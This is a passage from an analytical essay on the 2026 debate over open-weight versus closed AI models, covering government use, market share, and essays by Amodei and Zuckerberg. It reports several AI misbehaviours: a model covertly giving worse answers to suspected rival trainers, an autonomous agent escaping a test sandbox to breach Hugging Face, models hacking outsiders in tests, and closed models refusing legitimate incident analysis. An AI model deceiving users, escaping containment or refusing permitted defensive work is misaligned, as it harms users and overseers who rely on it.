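The courts split over the label, which rested on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin found that officials had used one to retaliate against a critic. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, because the law covers anyone able to manipulate how a product works. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA also calls the ruling a potentially coercive tool.

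The department quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement the day after Amodei's statement appeared. *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) describes the agreements with OpenAI and others as allowing "any lawful use". It is hard to tell from these descriptions how much OpenAI's limits would restrain the department.

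By May the department had agreements with eight companies. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Michael told CNBC that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner. He said the department was now also taking on open-source suppliers, which he called "a new effort here". The deal with the chipmaker Nvidia covers its open Nemotron models.

This case is awkward for the open-source argument because a closed developer tried to stop a government from using AI to watch its own citizens. Nobody can do that with open weights, because the government can download the model without asking the developer, remove the safeguards and ignore the licence. Open weights free every user from outside control, so they protect a ministry as well as a newspaper that the ministry wants to restrict.

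The refusal didn't achieve much, though. The department punished Anthropic and bought from its competitors. A developer can restrain a government only if no other developer offers an equally good model, so this check works best when AI is most concentrated, which is what open-source advocates want to avoid. The check also depends on the judgement of a company that voters cannot remove.

The ban had exceptions. Breaking Defense notes that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was reportedly using Mythos before the public could. If so, a state had exclusive use of one of the models most capable of hacking, the kind of imbalance open-source advocates fear. There is no public account of what the agency did with it.

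### Altering answers and watching users

Anthropic also altered answers and monitored users on its own initiative. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately worse answers to some questions about how to build powerful AI models, which *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls controversial. Anthropic did this without telling the affected users, who seemed to be training rival models, and later reversed the policy. Nobody was in physical danger, but this may be the purest example of what Surman meant by a gatekeeper, because a company was weakening its competitors' work. The secrecy made it worse, because a researcher who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly bad answer may build on it. With open weights, the developer can still train a model to answer some questions badly, but it can't single out particular users or change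 their copies later, and outsiders have a better chance of finding the fault.

The company kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. It could detect misuse only by monitoring use, and any government that wanted to know what people were asking would be interested in the same records. Anthropic says it has shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party in which the attackers tried to use Claude. It also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by withholding Claude from firms linked to the party.

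In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. OpenAI noticed the accounts because it could read the requests they sent to its closed model. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Meta's Llama, and Meta had no way to see what that copy was doing.

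### What states have done with open models

Reuters had reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's leading research institute, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Their system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions that matter to commanders. Meta said its terms prohibited military use, but it could not withdraw the model. ChatBIT was a modest system built on a small and already dated model, so it is better evidence of the limits of licences than of China's military strength. Within days of the report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

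China's armed forces soon had good open models made in China. In October 2025 Reuters described procurement notices and patents in which military bodies and their suppliers turned to open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for work that included drones and battlefield planning. Such documents show what armies want to build, not necessarily what they have in service.

States have used closed commercial AI in much the same way. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology after October 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could check against its own targeting systems. In September 2025, under pressure from reporters and its own staff, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian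 had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers.

States use whichever models they can get, open or closed, so these cases don't support a simple claim that closed models serve states and open models serve citizens. A closed model's supplier sometimes refuses or withdraws access, though usually late, while an open model's supplier can't do either once it has released the weights.

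### How concentrated is the market?

Advocates of open models often cite an estimate that three closed developers hold 88 per cent of business use. It comes from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, which surveyed American companies and estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of their spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic. It also estimated that the share of open models was 11 per cent, down from 19 per cent a year earlier.

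*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, is the source of two other common figures, that closed models have about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. Nagle and Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Together, the figures imply that closed models earned about six times as much as open ones for the same amount of text. Nagle and Yue argue that many customers overpay, since open models were nearly as good and far cheaper. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

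OpenRouter's data leave out anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, so they probably understate the use of open models, especially by people who want privacy. Neither study measures power directly, and a company with 40 per cent of the market has less power over its customers if they can quickly switch to an open model. Still, the figures count against LeCun's expectation that open models would soon be unbeatable, because American companies were legally free to choose open models and most of the money went to closed ones.

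Open-weight models trail closed ones by less in ability than in revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that has done paid work for AI developers, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (June 2026) described the latest Chinese open-weight models as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that Anthropic used as a substitute for Fable. These comparisons cover only released models, so they don't measure any advantage that laboratories get from exclusive use of unreleased ones.

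### Meta's retreat

Meta, which had argued hardest for open release, also became less willing to practise it. In 2024 Zuckerberg had predicted that Llama would come to lead the industry. In a July 2025 essay on "superintelligence", he wrote that he expected it to raise new safety concerns and warned that Meta might hold some models back. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first large model from its new and very expensive research group. It did not release the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

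Zuckerberg's caution is hard to reconcile with his balance-of-power argument, which should become stronger as models become more capable. He now seemed to accept his critics' view that some models might be too dangerous to publish. Meta may also have had a commercial motive, because it was spending far more on AI than in 2024 and had more reason to keep the results from competitors. Under either explanation, Meta decided whether to release its models, and it returned to open weights later in 2026.

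## July to December 2026: the argument restated and answered

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (the parts of websites and apps that users see), at roughly 40 per cent lower cost. Customers of the American closed developers now had a cheaper substitute that no American company or official could switch off.

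US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that Moonshot denied it and that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have influenced K3 much. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might restrict Chinese models, for instance by putting their developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would mean American firms needed a licence to deal with them.

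One of Axios' unnamed sources said that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, publicly accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". This would be regulatory capture much as LeCun had described it in 2023, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source and an adviser who had been warning of regulatory capture for years.

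### The letter of 24 July

The industry answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. Nvidia organised it, and 25 companies and organisations signed at first. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Mozilla, Meta, Amazon and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. OpenAI and Google joined after a few days, but Anthropic never signed. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had just described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

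The signatories write that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure", meaning parts whose breakdown stops the whole system. Users who lost Fable 5 in June experienced this kind of failure, but the phrase doesn't cover misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of cutting off a hospital in a given year. A hospital with three independent suppliers would lose all of them about once in 8,000 years. Now suppose that each organisation holding a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of letting it reach someone who will misuse it. The chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent with three holders and 40 per cent with ten. More holders therefore make people safer when one working copy is enough to protect them, but they also raise the risk of harm that a single careless holder could cause.

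The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They say nothing about governments commandeering AI companies, although the US government had shut off Fable 5 six weeks earlier. Like the Mozilla signatories in 2023, they worry about competition and dependence on suppliers.

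No ban followed that summer. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was defending open models by the day of the letter, and in late July there was still no executive order, regulation or ban, the technology site Notebookcheck reported. In August, Washington was still weighing restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. American developers remained free to publish their own models, and Meta did so in October.

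### Hugging Face's break-in

A week before the letter, Hugging Face had given the signatories their best example. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct what it had done, staff needed AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that no attack data or stolen passwords left the company's systems during this analysis.

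The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and the attacker was a combination of OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had been testing them in a supposedly isolated environment. So one closed developer lost control of its models, another's safeguards hindered the victim, and an open model did the work the closed ones had refused. GLM-5.2's developer had launched it on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 was shut down, and cited the shutdown as proof that nobody could rely on American models, The Next Web reported.

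Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could solve the refusal problem by verifying who is a defender and loosening safeguards for them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But defenders would still have to send their secrets to another company, and could lose access if a government ordered it.

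### Amodei's reply

By 27 July Anthropic's missing signature had drawn so much criticism that Amodei responded in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do little against terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

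Amodei's greatest fear is also a concentration of power. He worries that an authoritarian government will build better models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He writes that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes any models, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security ministry. This is a serious problem for the balance-of-power argument, because a state that hides its best model can still download the models that other countries publish. Their openness adds to that state's capabilities without revealing its secret model.

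He proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk that the model itself behaves dangerously. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-designed biological weapons threaten it too.

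The technology writer Mike Masnick thought this amounted to banning whatever makes open models good. In a Techdirt rebuttal two days later, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) described distillation as learning by observation, and noted that Anthropic had itself trained on pirated books and paid a large settlement to their authors. He argued that a test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only removes cheap competitors. That argument works against Amodei's worry about misuse but not against his worry about rival states. No American test would catch a secret military model, whereas making distillation harder might at least slow the people building it. Making distillation harder would also protect Anthropic's sales, and nothing in the policy separates the two effects.

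Masnick also objects that compulsory testing can become so expensive that only the largest companies can afford it. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. These exemptions would spare most small developers, but not one that caught up with the leaders, and that kind of competitor would do the most to spread power.

Amodei also doesn't say what should happen when an open model fails the test. If the developer may not publish a model that fails, the test is in effect a licence; otherwise, it only provides information. Just Security's article, which favours testing over a ban, would let regulators withdraw a model from the market if later tests reveal a flaw. Withdrawing an open model would stop companies from selling access to it, but downloaded copies would keep running.

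### Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August

Two weeks later Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg extends his balance-of-power argument to "superintelligence", AI beyond human ability. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He also argues that one person with superhuman skill in cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to make all systems more secure.

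A courtroom suits Zuckerberg's argument unusually well because both sides get to reply, a judge enforces the rules, and appeals can correct mistakes. A cyberattack has no judge, and the defenders may learn of it only afterwards. Attackers and defenders with equal models won't get equal results if patches take weeks to reach people's computers. Even in court, the two sides wouldn't be fully equal. Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy more of the AI lawyer's effort.

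Neither thought experiment requires open weights. A company could provide everyone with the same closed lawyer, and most of the essay is about a similar arrangement in which Meta would offer AI agents to billions of people, with free versions. Zuckerberg calls open source an important force against centralisation but promises only "some" open models. A company that ran everybody's lawyer would be extremely powerful. Zuckerberg seems aware of this, since he promises a private mode that Meta can't see into and gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releases. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, which means the directors would be overseeing the person who controls the company.

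The essay fills a gap in his 2024 letter, which relied on "larger actors" to check smaller ones and didn't ask who would check the larger ones. He now wants a balance "that favors individuals", and he lists government tyranny and surveillance among the risks of AI. He also argues that, when it comes to control of AI itself, the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. His 2024 letter didn't address this exclusive use of unreleased models.

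But Zuckerberg still wants the police and the military to have more computing power than the people they guard against, and sometimes better models. The state must therefore have enough power to stop any criminal but not enough to dominate its citizens. Democracies try to achieve this with courts, elections and limits on what officials may do. The main protection he offers is privacy, which stops a government from reading people's requests to AI but doesn't limit what it does with its own AI.

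His proposal for cooperation with Washington makes this harder. He wants laboratories to give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are saved copies of models still in training, along with engineers to help use them. The government could then repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model, and might have an advantage in using it for a time. Zuckerberg says this would not create an imbalance of power. But if laboratories hand over the weights, officials could run a model before anyone else outside the laboratory had it, and the developer could not see or refuse particular uses. A company in Anthropic's position in February could turn down a contract for mass surveillance and still be unable to stop the government from using its model for that purpose.

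Zuckerberg kept his promise to publish again. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and said a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks. It appeared on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions extra safety training and a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model free.

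### Can defence keep up in biology?

Amodei's sharpest disagreement with the July letter is about biology. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

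Zuckerberg accepts in his essay that there is little history to go on. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered, perhaps because it is less lucrative than cybercrime. He would limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, because he expects objects to be easier to control than knowledge. He would also have regulators approve new treatments faster. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge.

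The two men disagree about whether an attacker needs anything that a government can control. Screening DNA orders could stop most attackers, whatever their AI tells them, if making a dangerous virus requires made-to-order DNA from a few suppliers, but it won't help much if ordinary laboratory supplies are enough, as Amodei fears. Zuckerberg's willingness to adjust later is the weakest part of his answer, because the weights will already have been released by the time a harmful example appears. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton similarly criticized Zuckerberg for never explaining how he would handle a harm that society can't learn from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

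*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written test of a model's knowledge because it measures what people manage to do in the laboratory, and it supports LeCun's view that a recipe is the easy part.

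The trial's results, however, apply to the models of mid-2025, which were about a year older than Fable 5 and Kimi K3. A trial of this size can also miss a moderate effect. Its participants were novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. The results came out more than half a year after the models did. For testing before release to settle the question, as Amodei wants, the trials must get much faster or the releases must wait for them.

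### Control of the AI itself

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that concentrated power over AI is frightening. He mainly objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds AI, when developers can't yet reliably control it. He points to the models from Anthropic and OpenAI that hacked outside people and organisations during tests. If a developer can't restrain its own system, giving that system to everyone doesn't give anyone control over it.

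Zuckerberg answers that many AI agents serving different people would check one another, as competitors do in an economy. He says this could fail if an AI that improves itself learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. A laboratory with 5 per cent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of about five times everyone else's combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing power that most of it can go to people's own goals. That depends on every leading laboratory choosing to cooperate, including those he accuses of centralising AI. Downloadable copies of a model released months earlier could not compete with a self-improving AI that had such an advantage.

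### Whose power?

Some people who distrust Zuckerberg still agree with his conclusion. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) says it has worked to destroy Meta's surveillance-based business, but it "unfortunately" agreed with him that open-source AI is a defence against a future in which oligarchs control everything. Its support makes the argument harder to dismiss as a Meta sales pitch.

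*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) rejects both sides. Scott compares the July letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published four days later in which more than 1,300 people, mostly employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. He thinks the two would together produce a two-tier system, with adaptable models everywhere and the most powerful ones still in private hands. He adds that running open models at scale takes chips from Nvidia and data centres from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which signed the July letter. A hospital that switches from Claude to an open model may therefore only be paying a different large company. It could, however, move the model elsewhere. Scott acknowledges this only in part, saying that open weights may reduce dependence on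 a particular provider.

To address the shortage of computing power, Konwinski proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists could work on the most advanced AI without joining a closed laboratory. He doesn't want "openness at all costs". He accepts that the commons would never match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes it would find methods and safety techniques they overlook. Somebody would still have to decide who gets to use its computers and which models are safe to publish, and he doesn't say who.

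The most persuasive defence of open weights in these months depends little on the balance-of-power argument. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who plans a protest overnight with an AI assistant on her own laptop, so that no company can pass her requests to a government. She needs to keep her plans secret from the state, not overpower it. Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, adds that closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

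He admits that this is still partly an aspiration, because models small enough for a phone aren't yet good enough to run the assistants activists need. Muse Spark Open shows how wide the gap is. Meta advertises it as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, by which it means two Apple M5 Ultra Mac Studios with a terabyte of memory between them. A newspaper could buy those, but a student in Tehran probably couldn't, and would have to choose between a weaker private model and a stronger one on somebody else's computer.

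### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have restricted access to the research.

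For a time, two companies and one government, which reads foreign communications as part of its work, knew something about everyone's security that no one else did. Outsiders can't examine the findings, so the public has to take the companies' and the government's word that the danger is not immediate. This is close to the scenario Zuckerberg called the most dangerous. Open release of existing models would not have prevented it, because the models involved were unreleased.

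The case for withholding is nevertheless strong. Programmers can often patch a software bug in days, but they can't patch a mathematical weakness, so banks, governments and websites must replace the affected systems. Even after bringing their own plans forward by years, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Publishing the method now would give attackers those months to use it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had argued more generally in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that if attackers and defenders get the same model at the same moment, attackers can do a lot of damage before the patches are ready. Defenders need the better model first, and open release can at most give it to them at the same time as attackers.

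It is unclear how long a head start lasts. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third may well do the same, and the companies themselves note that not all laboratories are American. Open models might also catch up before the replacement is complete, though Epoch AI's three-month estimate of their lag doesn't cover unreleased models. A government that made the same discovery would have a strong reason to keep it secret and go on reading other people's messages.
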